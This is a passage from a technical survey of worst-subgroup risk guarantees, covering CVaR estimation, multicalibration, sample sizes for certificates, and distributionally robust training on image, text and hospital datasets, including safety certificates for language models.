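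(1/α) × average of (ℓ − μ̂(Z)) over the second part, counting only marked cases.

Suppose the regression predicts a failure rate of 15% for the minority, who actually fail 20% of the time, and 2.5% for everyone else. The tail average of the predictions at α = 10% is 15%. The marked cases are the minority, so the correction adds five percentage points and gives the right answer of 20%.

Apart from small differences at the threshold, the corrected estimate is the observed average loss of the cases that the regression marked as the worst. So the regression only has to rank the profiles correctly around the threshold. Ranking errors there have little effect, because they swap a profile just above the threshold for one just below it, with almost the same risk. A first-order error in the fitted risks therefore produces only a second-order error in the estimate.

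If the regression fails to find the pattern in the failures, the estimate tends to be too low, because the marked cases are one subgroup of mass α and their true loss cannot exceed that of the worst such subgroup. In the extreme case, where the regression marks a random tenth of the users, the estimate is 3.8% and the model looks equally good for everyone. The operator can partly guard against this by trying several regression methods and focusing on the highest corrected estimate, but then needs fresh data to confirm it.

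Li and colleagues use cross-fitting, because splitting the data only once would waste half of it. They divide the cases into several folds, fit the regression on all but one, evaluate on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been used for evaluation. They prove that the averaged estimate has an approximately normal error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if the fitted risks converge more slowly, at a rate a little faster than n^(−1/3), so the operator can attach an ordinary confidence interval. The proof requires the conditional risk to vary smoothly around the threshold, without a large block of tied profiles. A second result, for finite samples, depends on the regression's out-of-sample error rather than its number of parameters, so it can apply to deep networks.

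Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, also separates finding a subgroup from testing it. In an audit of image classifiers, a rule used validation data to choose one of four groups, and Mansouri froze the choice before looking at the test results. The rule chose water birds photographed over water. The classifiers were 93.2% accurate on this group when the background was replaced with another water background, but 40.6% accurate when it was replaced with land. The audit's tail measure concerns how much the data reveal about the label once the background is taken into account, so it does not bound a group's loss. With only four equally weighted groups, it also reduces to the value for the worst one. Freezing the choice is useful for loss audits too, because the group that looks worst in a sample looks that way partly by chance.

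### Drug doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues applied their estimator to dose prediction for warfarin, the blood thinner from their earlier illustration, using data on 4,788 patients. They wanted a guarantee for patients of every kind, so they used every recorded feature as Z, including genetic markers and existing conditions. They compared linear regression, ridge regression (a linear method that penalises large coefficients), and two methods based on decision trees.

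Previous work had found that linear regression predicted doses as well as more complex methods on average. The new estimates showed that it also matched them on the worst subgroups, down to α = 5%, or about 240 patients. A hospital could therefore choose the simpler model without getting worse predictions for such groups. But all four models did much worse on these subgroups than on average, with losses at α = 5% up to six times the average. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a loss six times as large means a typical error about two and a half times as large.

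The second experiment concerned the choice between four neural networks that assign satellite images to 62 categories of land use. Li and colleagues evaluated the networks on 11,483 images from before the end of 2013, then checked them on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Two of the networks used the DenseNet architecture. Both were trained to minimise the average loss, but the training of one also penalised features whose relation to the label varied between settings (invariant training). The third network used the DPN-68 architecture, and the fourth was a version of CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

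| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, average loss | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The attributes were each image's metadata, such as its location, year and cloud cover, with or without the correct category. On the earlier images, the four models had nearly the same accuracy, and the DenseNet with invariant training had the best average loss. CLIP did best on the tail measure, by a margin that grew as α fell. CLIP also did best on the later images, both overall and in Africa, where all four models were least accurate.

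This result is encouraging, but it is only one correct choice among four models on one dataset. The researchers included CLIP because earlier studies had already found it robust, so it was a likely winner. The bound also didn't cover the later images, which came from a different distribution. The experiment does show that the tail measure can detect a difference between models that isn't visible in their average accuracy.

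Adding the correct category to Z considerably increased the estimated tail loss for every model. Some categories are much harder than others, and when Z omits the category, the losses on easy and hard images with the same metadata average out. Someone who monitors a single type of land use needs the category in Z to get a guarantee for that type, but someone who needs only regional totals may not.

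### Guarantees over a specified family of groups

Even when membership depends only on attributes, the worst subgroup may not be recognisable. A subgroup can combine any profiles, so the worst one might contain young men with one condition, older women with another, and nobody in between. Two other lines of work restrict the groups further, to a family with a simple structure.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, start from a classifier that gives a positive answer to black men and white women only. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, half of each race and half of each sex receive a positive answer, and a check of one attribute at a time finds no problem. They therefore specify a family G of groups, such as all those that combine values of several protected attributes ("black and female and over sixty"), and require every group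 in it to satisfy

(group's share of the population) × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ.

The rate can be the share of positive answers or the false positive rate. For the false positive rate, the first factor is the share of the population who are in the group and whose correct answer is negative.

Multiplying by the group's size lets small groups differ more from the overall rate. With γ = 0.01, the positive rate of a group that makes up 10% of the population can differ from the overall rate by 10 points, and that of a 2% group by 50 points. The weighting also makes it statistically feasible to audit many groups, because even a large error in a tiny group's estimated rate changes the product very little. The data required grow with the complexity of the family G and of the class of classifiers. For groups defined by combinations of d yes-or-no attributes, the data required grow roughly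 in proportion to d, although the number of groups grows exponentially.

The obstacle is computational. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group that violates the condition is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule in G that predicts the classifier's answers slightly better than chance whenever a good enough rule exists. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always do this, even for simple combinations of attributes. In practice, ordinary learning methods often succeed. Using linear regression to search for violations on a dataset about crime in US communities, the researchers obtained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across all groups that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes can define.

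This condition concerns equal treatment, while W_α limits how badly any group fares. A classifier that gives everybody the same answer satisfies the condition for every group, however many mistakes it makes, so Kearns and colleagues minimise error subject to it. Under both approaches, a guarantee cannot cover groups defined by the outcome. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could otherwise accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified.

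Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, ask for accurate probabilities instead. A predictor is calibrated on a group if, for example, about 30% of the members to whom it gives a 30% chance of repaying a loan do repay. Calibration on a large group is a weak requirement. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repayment, which would be calibrated but would hurt the members who are likely to repay. *Multicalibration* requires calibration, within a tolerance ε, on every set in a specified family, provided the set makes up at least a share α of the population. (The paper writes α for the tolerance and γ for the share.) If one of these sets consists of the community's creditworthy members, the lender can no longer give them all the community's average.

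The algorithm looks for a set and a predicted value where the predictions are off by more than the tolerance, moves those predictions towards the observed rate, and repeats until it finds no more errors that large. For a family of N sets, it needs on the order of log N / (ε^5.5 α^1.5) labelled cases, and its running time is proportional to N. A faster search is possible when weak agnostic learning is easy for the family, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that in general the two problems are about equally hard.

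They also prove that multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. The mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities is less than 6ε higher than for the best predictor in any chosen reference class. For rare failures, this bound is weak unless ε is very small. In the running example, predicting a 3.8% chance of failure for every request gives a mean squared difference of only 0.003, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.0005.

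Multicalibration doesn't promise a low loss. If an outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, a predictor that always answers 50% is perfectly multicalibrated, and any decision based on it is wrong half the time. An operator can, however, use multicalibration to address the main weakness of the evaluation method above, which is that a poor regression makes the worst subgroup look too good. Suppose the operator multicalibrates μ̂, the predictor of the model's own failures. For any set S in the family with mass at least α, the true failure rate is then within about ε of the average prediction on S, and that average cannot exceed the CVaR of the predictions. So

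failure rate of S ≤ CVaR_α of μ̂ + ε, approximately.

This holds even if μ̂ is wrong about many individual profiles. In the running example, a regression that found no pattern would predict 3.8% for everyone, which is off by 16.2 points on the minority. If the minority is one of the sets in the family, the algorithm must correct the predictions before it can stop. Otherwise, it may stop without correcting them.

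## How much data does a certificate need?

Most of the bounds so far treat the data distribution P as known. An operator has only a sample from P, and the CVaR of a sample is too low on average. Suppose the operator tests ten random requests at α = 10%, so that the worst tenth is a single request. The sample CVaR is 100% if any of the ten fails and 0% otherwise. At a failure rate of 3.8%, the sample CVaR averages 32%, while the true value is 38%. The sample CVaR is biased because the threshold formula takes a minimum over η. For each fixed η the sample gives the right value on average, but minimizing tends to select thresholds where the sample value happened to be low.

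A certificate therefore adds a margin to the sample value. It is a number U, computed from n test cases, with the following property:

> With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test cases, E_Q[ℓ] ≤ U for every subgroup Q of mass at least α.

With δ = 5%, at most one sample in twenty produces a false limit. There are infinitely many subgroups, but the operator doesn't have to correct for their number because the CVaR limits them all and is the only quantity to estimate.

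### Why the effective sample is αn

At the best threshold η, at most a share α of cases have losses above η, and only those cases contribute to the average excess. In a test of 10,000 requests at α = 0.1%, the estimate of the tail is therefore based on roughly ten requests.

Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, derives a bound from this for losses between 0 and B. At the best threshold, the average excess is α × (CVaR − η), which is at most αB. Each excess is also at most B, so its variance is at most αB². The average of n excesses then has a standard error of at most B√(α/n), and dividing by α gives B/√(αn). Halving the margin therefore takes four times as much data, and keeping the same margin for groups a tenth of the size takes ten times as much.

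A single test case can also shift the sample CVaR by up to B/(αn). For a pass-or-fail loss and 10,000 requests, that is 0.1 percentage points at α = 10% and 10 points at α = 0.1%. A hospital might want to publish the figure under differential privacy, which limits what the result can reveal about any one patient, usually by adding random noise in proportion to this maximum shift. With a privacy parameter of 0.1 (fairly strict), the noise would average 1 point in size at α = 10% and 100 points at α = 0.1%.

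No estimator can improve on the 1/√(αn) rate in general. The proof compares two cases that the operator can't reliably distinguish using a sample. With α = 10% and n = 1,000, for example, a failure rate of 5% gives a CVaR of 50%, and a failure rate of 5.7% gives a CVaR of 57%. The operator expects 50 failures in the first case and 57 in the second, but chance moves the count by about 7 either way. Even the best rule for guessing the case from the sample is wrong about 31% of the time, and an estimate closer to the wrong case's CVaR is off by at least 3.5 points. For other values of α and n, the CVaR gap that the operator can't reliably detect stays proportional to 1/√(αn).

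Both of these worlds have a large CVaR. When the CVaR is small, a smaller margin is enough. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound in which the CVaR replaces the range of the loss under the square root, so the margin is of order √(CVaR/(αn)) plus a term of order 1/(αn).

### Two bounds for graded losses

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, gave a bound with explicit constants. For losses between a and b, it is

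U = sample CVaR + (b − a) × √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αn)).

Brown's theorem assumes that the loss has a continuous distribution. This is a minor restriction, because adding a tiny random number to every loss removes ties and barely changes the CVaR.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, start from the whole distribution of losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of cases with losses at or below any level is at most ε lower than the sample share, where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The worst distribution that fits this limit moves a share ε of the probability from the lowest losses to the highest possible loss, b. Its CVaR is

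U = { ε × b + (α − ε) × (average of the worst share α − ε of the sample) } / α,

or simply b if ε is at least α. The limit depends on the highest possible loss but not on the lowest; the published paper had these the wrong way round, and Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*.

The table gives the margins for 100,000 test cases at 95% confidence, with losses between 0 and 1. For the second bound it shows the largest possible margin, which applies when the sample loss at the (1 − α)-quantile is 0.

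| α | αn | Brown | Thomas and Learned-Miller, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 4.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 14 points | 39 points |
| 0.1% | 100 | 45 points | no information |

Brown's margin grows with 1/√α and Thomas and Learned-Miller's with 1/α, so Brown's is better for small groups when most losses are zero. But Thomas and Learned-Miller's margin shrinks as the loss at the quantile approaches b, while Brown's doesn't depend on how the losses are distributed. Thomas and Learned-Miller found their bound significantly tighter in most of their experiments. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses both results to plan the actions of agents that can't fully observe their surroundings.

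Pass-or-fail losses allow a tighter limit. Their CVaR is p/α (capped at 1), so the operator needs only an upper limit on the failure rate p. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the highest p at which the probability of seeing as few failures as observed, or fewer, is still δ. If 380 of 10,000 tested requests fail, the limit on p is 4.13%, which gives a CVaR limit of 41% at α = 10%. From the same data, Brown's bound gives 52% and Thomas and Learned-Miller's gives 50%.

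### When nothing fails

The calculation is simplest when the test finds no failures. A model with failure rate p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln 20 is almost exactly 3. So after n clean trials, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, and that no subgroup of mass α has a failure rate above 3/(αn). To certify a limit of τ, the operator needs

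n ≈ 3/(ατ).

For τ = 5%, this gives the following numbers.

| Minimum mass α | Highest overall failure rate allowed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| One in a million | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |

A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the permitted rate, it will average 1.5 failures in a test of this length and have only a 22% chance of none. An operator can plan a longer test that allows some failures. At α = 0.1%, a test that allows one failure needs about 95,000 trials, and one that allows ten needs about 340,000.

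These numbers are much larger than the 59 clean trials that are enough to certify a 5% limit for a known group when its members are tested directly. Direct testing needs fewer trials because the operator can recruit members of the group, which requires knowing who they are. If the operator can test only random requests, labelling the group barely reduces the number needed, since 60,000 random requests contain only about 60 from any particular group of mass 0.1%.

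### Larger balls and heavier tails

The larger divergence balls described earlier give higher limits and also need more data. If a model fails on one request in 10,000 and the operator tests 10,000 requests, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no failures. The estimated worst-case risk is then zero for every ball, although the true risks differ greatly. The table uses α = 10% and sets each ball to its covering radius, the smallest that includes every subgroup of mass α. The column k is the power in the definition of the Cressie–Read divergences.

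| Set of distributions | True worst-case risk | Fastest general rate | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups of mass α or more (CVaR) | 0.1% | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Chi-square, k = 2 | 3% | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| k = 1.5 | 8% | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| k = 1.1 | 24% | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |

Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for losses with a fixed upper limit, their estimator's error for the balls shrinks as n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithmic factors, where k* = k/(k − 1). They also show that no other estimator can beat this rate for every data distribution. Convergence slows because the worst-case risk depends on the average of the k*-th power of the excess loss, so very rare events can dominate it. For the Kullback–Leibler ball, the limit as k approaches 1, the true risk in this example is 32%, and missing a one-in-n failure causes an error of order 1/log n. Halving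 that error requires squaring the sample size.

The same rates apply to training a model on the worst-case risk, but they describe the hardest data distributions. For one fixed distribution, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error of the trained parameters eventually shrinks as 1/√n, provided that the problem is smooth and has a single well-defined solution. They also derive confidence intervals for this case. A developer can't determine from this result how large a sample has to be before the faster rate applies.

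If losses have no upper limit, a sample alone can't certify anything. Suppose one request in a million causes a loss of a million and the rest cause none. The average loss is 1 and the CVaR at 10% is 10, yet a test of 60,000 requests has a 94% chance of recording only zeros. The operator therefore has to assume something about losses the test didn't record. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes a limit on a moment of the loss (the average of the loss raised to some power) and estimates CVaR after truncating the largest observations. Under that assumption, large errors again become exponentially unlikely as the sample grows. The guarantee holds only if the assumed limit is correct, which the operator can't verify from the sample.

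### Fixed and shrinking radii

Many papers on distributionally robust optimisation use a ball whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Duchi and Namkoong point out that this ball serves a different purpose from protecting unknown subgroups. It accounts for the difference between the sample and P, and the worst-case loss over it is an upper confidence limit on the ordinary average loss.

The variance formula for the chi-square ball makes the difference concrete. With a radius of r/n, the worst-case risk on the sample is

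sample average + √(r × sample variance / n).

Choosing r = 2.7 gives the textbook 95% upper limit on an average, which is 4.1% for the 10,000 tested requests with 380 failures. This ball has a radius of 0.00027, so it covers only subgroups that make up at least 99.97% of the population. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the much smaller minority, whose failure rate is 20%. The fixed radius of 9, which covers every subgroup of mass 10%, gives a bound of about 61% on the same sample.

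The 61% is an estimate, and a fixed radius doesn't account for its sampling error. A certificate for subgroups therefore needs a margin for that error as well as the fixed radius. So when a paper uses the phrase "distributionally robust", it helps to check whether the radius depends on the sample size n.

### Certificates for language models

Several recent methods apply these ideas to language models. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) limits the CVaR of toxicity as judged by people. For each prompt, the system generates several responses, removes those that an automatic scorer rates above a threshold, and declines to answer if none are left. Human raters score the responses to a set of test prompts, and the loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the remaining responses. The developer then raises the threshold as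 far as possible while the upper confidence limit on the CVaR stays within the target. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer agrees poorly with people, but a poor scorer leads to more refusals.

The main version relies on a normal approximation, which is accurate only for large samples. On the 10,000 requests with 380 failures, its formula would give a limit of 41%, which matches Clopper–Pearson to the nearest percentage point. But if a test finds no failures, the sample variance is zero, so the margin is also zero, even after only ten trials. For rare failures, the developer needs a limit that is valid at any sample size. Chen and colleagues describe some, including one based on the same kind of band around the distribution that Thomas and Learned-Miller use.

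A later paper, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the threshold after every response. It proves that after T responses, the CVaR of the losses that actually occurred exceeds the target by at most an amount of order 1/√T. The proof requires losses to be bounded but assumes nothing about where the prompts come from. The constants are large, though. For losses between 0 and 1 and α = 10%, the bound on the excess is about 31.5/√T, plus a smaller term. With a target of 5%, the CVaR after 10,000 responses is guaranteed only to be at most about 37%, and bringing the bound on the excess down to 5 percentage points takes about 400,000 responses. These are worst-case figures, and the actual excess may be much smaller.

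Other methods certify plain failure rates. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful response. Ordinary sampling rarely finds harmful responses from a well-trained model, so it usually gives a lower bound of zero. The paper's method steers generation towards harmful text to obtain a higher lower bound that is still valid. This bound can prove a model is unsafe, but certifying safety requires an upper bound.

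### What voids a certificate

Reusing test data is the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a prompt on the same n cases and certifies one that has no failures. If every version has a true failure rate of 3/n, each has a 5% chance of a clean result. If their results are independent, at least one will be clean 99% of the time. The standard remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for language models that screen requests. It keeps only the prompts whose Clopper–Pearson limit, at the reduced δ, is within the target, then uses separate harmless requests to pick the most useful one. With 100 candidates, the 3 in the zero-failure formula becomes 7.6, so a certificate at α = 0.1% and τ = 5% needs about 152,000 clean trials instead of 60,000. Testing until the results look good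 also raises the chance of a false certificate.

Dependent cases also make the sample look larger than it effectively is. Suppose 60,000 clean requests come from 600 users with 100 requests each, and each user's requests either all succeed or all fail. The test then contains only 600 independent trials, and the 5% limit holds only for groups of mass at least 10%, instead of at least 0.1%.

A certificate applies only to the exact system tested, so changing the prompt, tools or model weights requires a new certificate. Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code would need new certificates often. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* requires fresh reference data after every adopted change and divides the permitted error probability among the steps. If a developer wanted a separate zero-failure certificate for each of 50 versions, with 95% confidence in all of them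 together, each version would need about 138,000 trials without a failure at α = 0.1% and τ = 5%. A certificate also does not cover a population that differs from the one that supplied the test cases.

A bound such as Brown's holds only at an α fixed in advance, so choosing α after seeing the results voids it. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound remains valid because its band covers the whole distribution of losses, which gives limits that hold at every α simultaneously. The Clopper–Pearson limit for pass-or-fail losses also remains valid, since a single limit on p determines the entire curve. These two bounds therefore suit an operator who wants to use the results to find the smallest group that a model can protect.

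More data can't solve the problem of missing outcomes. A hospital, for example, may never learn what happened to patients who went elsewhere for later care. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which a quarter of outcomes are recorded, half of them positive and half negative. One model always predicts negative and the other always predicts positive. If every missing outcome is negative, their CVaRs at α = 50% are 25% and 100%. If every missing outcome is positive, the two figures swap. The records are identical in both cases, so even unlimited records would not be enough to tell which model is safer.

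To get a certificate, the hospital must assume a limit on how much the odds of a positive outcome differ between recorded and missing cases with the same attributes. Mansouri derives the exact range of CVaRs that fits the records and this limit, and confidence bounds that remain valid after choosing among models. The hospital can also track down some of the missing outcomes, starting with those that could change the tail most. In an experiment that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

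## Does training on the worst losses help real minority groups?

Training on the worst losses has helped some minority groups, but usually less than training with group labels would have, and often with worse results for everyone else. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compared training methods on the task of predicting whether the person in a celebrity photograph has blond hair. With ordinary training, accuracy was 47% on the worst group, blond men. Training on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) raised worst-group accuracy to 64%, and training with group labels raised it to 89%. On one of the study's language tasks, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Even these results relied on group labels, because the researchers chose the training settings using validation data labelled by group.

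### One training step

Developers train neural networks on small batches of cases and adjust the model a little after each batch. Without its outlier trimming, the algorithm of Zhai and colleagues has four steps:

1. Draw a batch and compute the model's loss on each case.
2. Find the threshold η that minimises the worst-case formula on that batch.
3. Give weight to the cases above η and none to the cases below it.
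4. Change the model slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.

The procedure then repeats from the first step on the next batch. The model has changed, so different kinds of cases may have losses above the threshold.

Suppose a batch has the ten losses used earlier (14, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0). Ordinary training gives each case a weight of 10%, while CVaR at α = 25% uses only the three highest losses. The chi-square ball that covers the same subgroups puts weight only on the five losses above its threshold of about 2.8, with 56% on the highest and 1% on the fifth highest.

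### What a step costs and what a small batch misses

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, worked out how much computation this takes when the loss is convex and cannot change too steeply, counting each time the algorithm computes the gradient of one case's loss. To get within ε of the lowest achievable average loss, ordinary training needs on the order of 1/ε² gradients. For CVaR, their method needs on the order of 1/(αε²), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can do better in general. Protecting groups a tenth of the size therefore takes about ten times as many gradients, but the number doesn't grow with the size of the dataset or the number of parameters.

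The CVaR of a batch, like that of any sample, underestimates the population CVaR on average. Levy and colleagues show that for n cases with losses between 0 and B, the shortfall can be of order B/√(αn). A small batch can also change which groups the training protects. With α = 1% and a batch of 50, the worst 1% is half a case, so the whole update comes from the case with the highest loss. That case's weight rises from 1/50 of the batch to all of it, so no case can receive more than 50 times its usual weight over many batches. The training objective therefore covers subgroups that make up at least 2% of the population, instead of 1%.

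One remedy is to use a larger batch only occasionally. The algorithm tosses a coin repeatedly to decide how many times to double the batch. It computes the gradient on the enlarged batch, subtracts the average of the gradients on its two halves, and scales up the difference to compensate for how rarely it draws a batch of that size. On average, this gives the same gradient as always using the largest batch, with much less computation. But the occasional large corrections add noise, and in the experiments this method was slower than ordinary batches.

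In practice the bias was small, and batches of more than ten cases usually came close to the best value of the objective. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, batches of 5,000 got within 2% of that value in 16.5 minutes, while processing the whole dataset at every step took 380 minutes. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle, at least for the linear classifiers in these experiments.

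### Evidence in favour

Duchi and Namkoong give a theoretical reason to expect good results. Their result for groups with different centres, described earlier, has a counterpart for prediction. In the prediction version, each group's outcomes follow a different linear relationship, with normally distributed noise, and the developer must fit one linear model to everybody. As α approaches zero, the CVaR solution again approaches the *minimax* solution, the model with the lowest possible squared error on its worst group.

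This works because the prediction errors within each group are normally distributed. Far enough into the tail, almost all the cases come from the worst group, meaning the one with the largest typical error, however small that group is. With real data, though, a developer can't make α arbitrarily small, because the estimate depends on only about αn cases. The typical error also includes noise, so the worst group may be the one whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

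Duchi and Namkoong also tested worst-case training on images of digits. They took 60,000 handwritten digits, replaced between 0% and 10% of them with typed ones, and trained linear classifiers on features from a neural network. The training data did not mark which digits were typed. The worst-case version used a chi-square ball with a radius of 100, large enough to cover every subgroup that makes up about 1% or more of the data.

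| Typed share of training data | Error on typed digits, ordinary training | Error on typed digits, worst-case training | Error on typed 9s, ordinary training | Error on typed 9s, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The error on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 points. The unlabelled minority gained a lot with almost no harm to the majority, which is close to what the theory guarantees. Some digits did get worse, such as typed 6s, whose error rose from 35.6% to 38.4% when the training data had no typed digits. But the ball doesn't cover typed digits in that case, because it can only reweight images in the training data.

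Levy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 typed digits added to the 60,000 handwritten ones, and trained on CVaR as well as on chi-square risks. The logarithmic loss of the worst subgroup fell by between 17.5% and 27%, with little harm to the average, but accuracy on that subgroup improved only slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst categories rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point. They conclude that the benefits appear mainly in graded losses. This fits the earlier result that, for pass-or-fail losses, minimising the worst-case risk amounts to minimising the average.

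A third experiment, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, is harder to interpret. Duchi and Namkoong counted an answer as correct if the true breed was among the model's top five guesses. Worst-case training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, but it also raised overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. They suspect the method acted partly as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting quirks of the training data.

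### Benchmarks with known groups

Each of the four datasets in *Just Train Twice* contains a shortcut that fails for a small group of cases. In Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, few men are blond. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions often contain negation words. In CivilComments, comments that mention certain demographic groups are more often toxic.

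Liu and colleagues trained models on the average loss, on CVaR (using the batch algorithm of Levy and colleagues), and with a simple method of their own, Just Train Twice. This method briefly trains a first model, then trains a second with extra copies of the training cases that the first got wrong. Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training case, served as a benchmark for what labels can achieve.

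| Accuracy on the worst group | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average over the four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. By the same calculation, CVaR closed about 21%.

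CVaR's gain on CelebA also came with a drop in average accuracy, from 95.6% to 82.5%. In 10,000 photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data, CVaR would classify about 15 more of the 85 blond men correctly, but it would make about 1,300 more mistakes overall. Group DRO helped the worst group more and lowered average accuracy by only 2.7 points.

Zhai and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *DORO*. They trained an image network on CelebA ten times and a language model on CivilComments five times, with 16 overlapping groups in each dataset. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

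| Training method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 53.9% ± 2.0 | 92.0% | 64.6% ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% ± 2.3 | 89.1% | 63.9% ± 4.4 |
| Chi-square | 83.9% | 67.8% ± 3.2 | 90.1% | 65.6% ± 1.5 |

The CelebA result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding. On CivilComments, neither worst-case method clearly beat ordinary training. The paper's remedy for outliers, trimming the highest losses, raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy to 72.2% on CelebA and 68.0% on CivilComments.

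The best value of α for CelebA differed widely between the two studies. Liu and colleagues got their best result at 0.85%, about the share of blond men. Zhai and colleagues got theirs at 10%, although their smallest group was only about 0.8% of the data. CVaR at 10% doesn't bound the loss of such a small group, so the theory doesn't explain the improvement. Both studies tuned α, and the best value had no consistent relation to the size of the group that needed protection.

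### Hard cases and hard groups

Liu and colleagues then looked at which cases CVaR was training on. On CelebA, the worst 0.85% of cases were numerous enough to include nearly all the blond men, but contained only 13% of them. Just Train Twice used a much longer list, which contained 95%. On Waterbirds, CVaR's selection kept changing during training and at times included as few as 20% of the worst group, while Just Train Twice's fixed list included nearly 90%.

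To test whether the constant reselection did harm, Liu and colleagues changed Just Train Twice so that it updated its list during training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% with a fixed list. It fell to 77.1% when the list was updated every 10 passes through the data and to 72.1% when it was updated every 20. Updating every 50 passes gave 88.6%, so the harm seems to come from frequent updates. These results come from one dataset, and Liu and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for them.

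Another test replaced every case on the list with a random case from the same group. Accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. It should have fallen much further if the second model was learning from the particular mistakes on the list. The list helped because of how many cases it contained from each group, and the individual hard cases had little value of their own. High losses were useful because they pointed to neglected groups.

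Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *Alpha and Prejudice*. When α is small, few cases take part in each update, and a case with a high loss may have a gradient of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Their method weights each case by how closely its gradient matches the average gradient of the worst share α. A case with a modest loss can then receive a large weight if learning from it would also help the worst cases. They report better results than earlier methods on fairness benchmarks.

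### Hospital records

A large clinical study suggests that missing labels are only part of the problem. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from three databases of hospital records, the largest with 212,140 patients. It compared ordinary training with several alternatives, including separate models for each group, balanced sampling and five versions of Group DRO. The study did not test label-free CVaR, because its worst-case methods were given each patient's group, based on recorded categories of age, sex, and race and ethnicity.

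No approach consistently beat ordinary training, whether for the whole population, the worst group or each group separately. The exceptions were small and scattered. When the groups were defined by age, Group DRO worsened predictions of in-hospital death, especially for younger patients.

High loss can direct training to the wrong group, as the death rates in that task show. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted each group's death rate for every patient in it would have an average logarithmic loss of 0.17 on the older group and 0.04 on the younger one, because outcomes are less predictable in the group where deaths are more common. Worst-case training therefore concentrates on the oldest patients, whether or not the model could do better for them.

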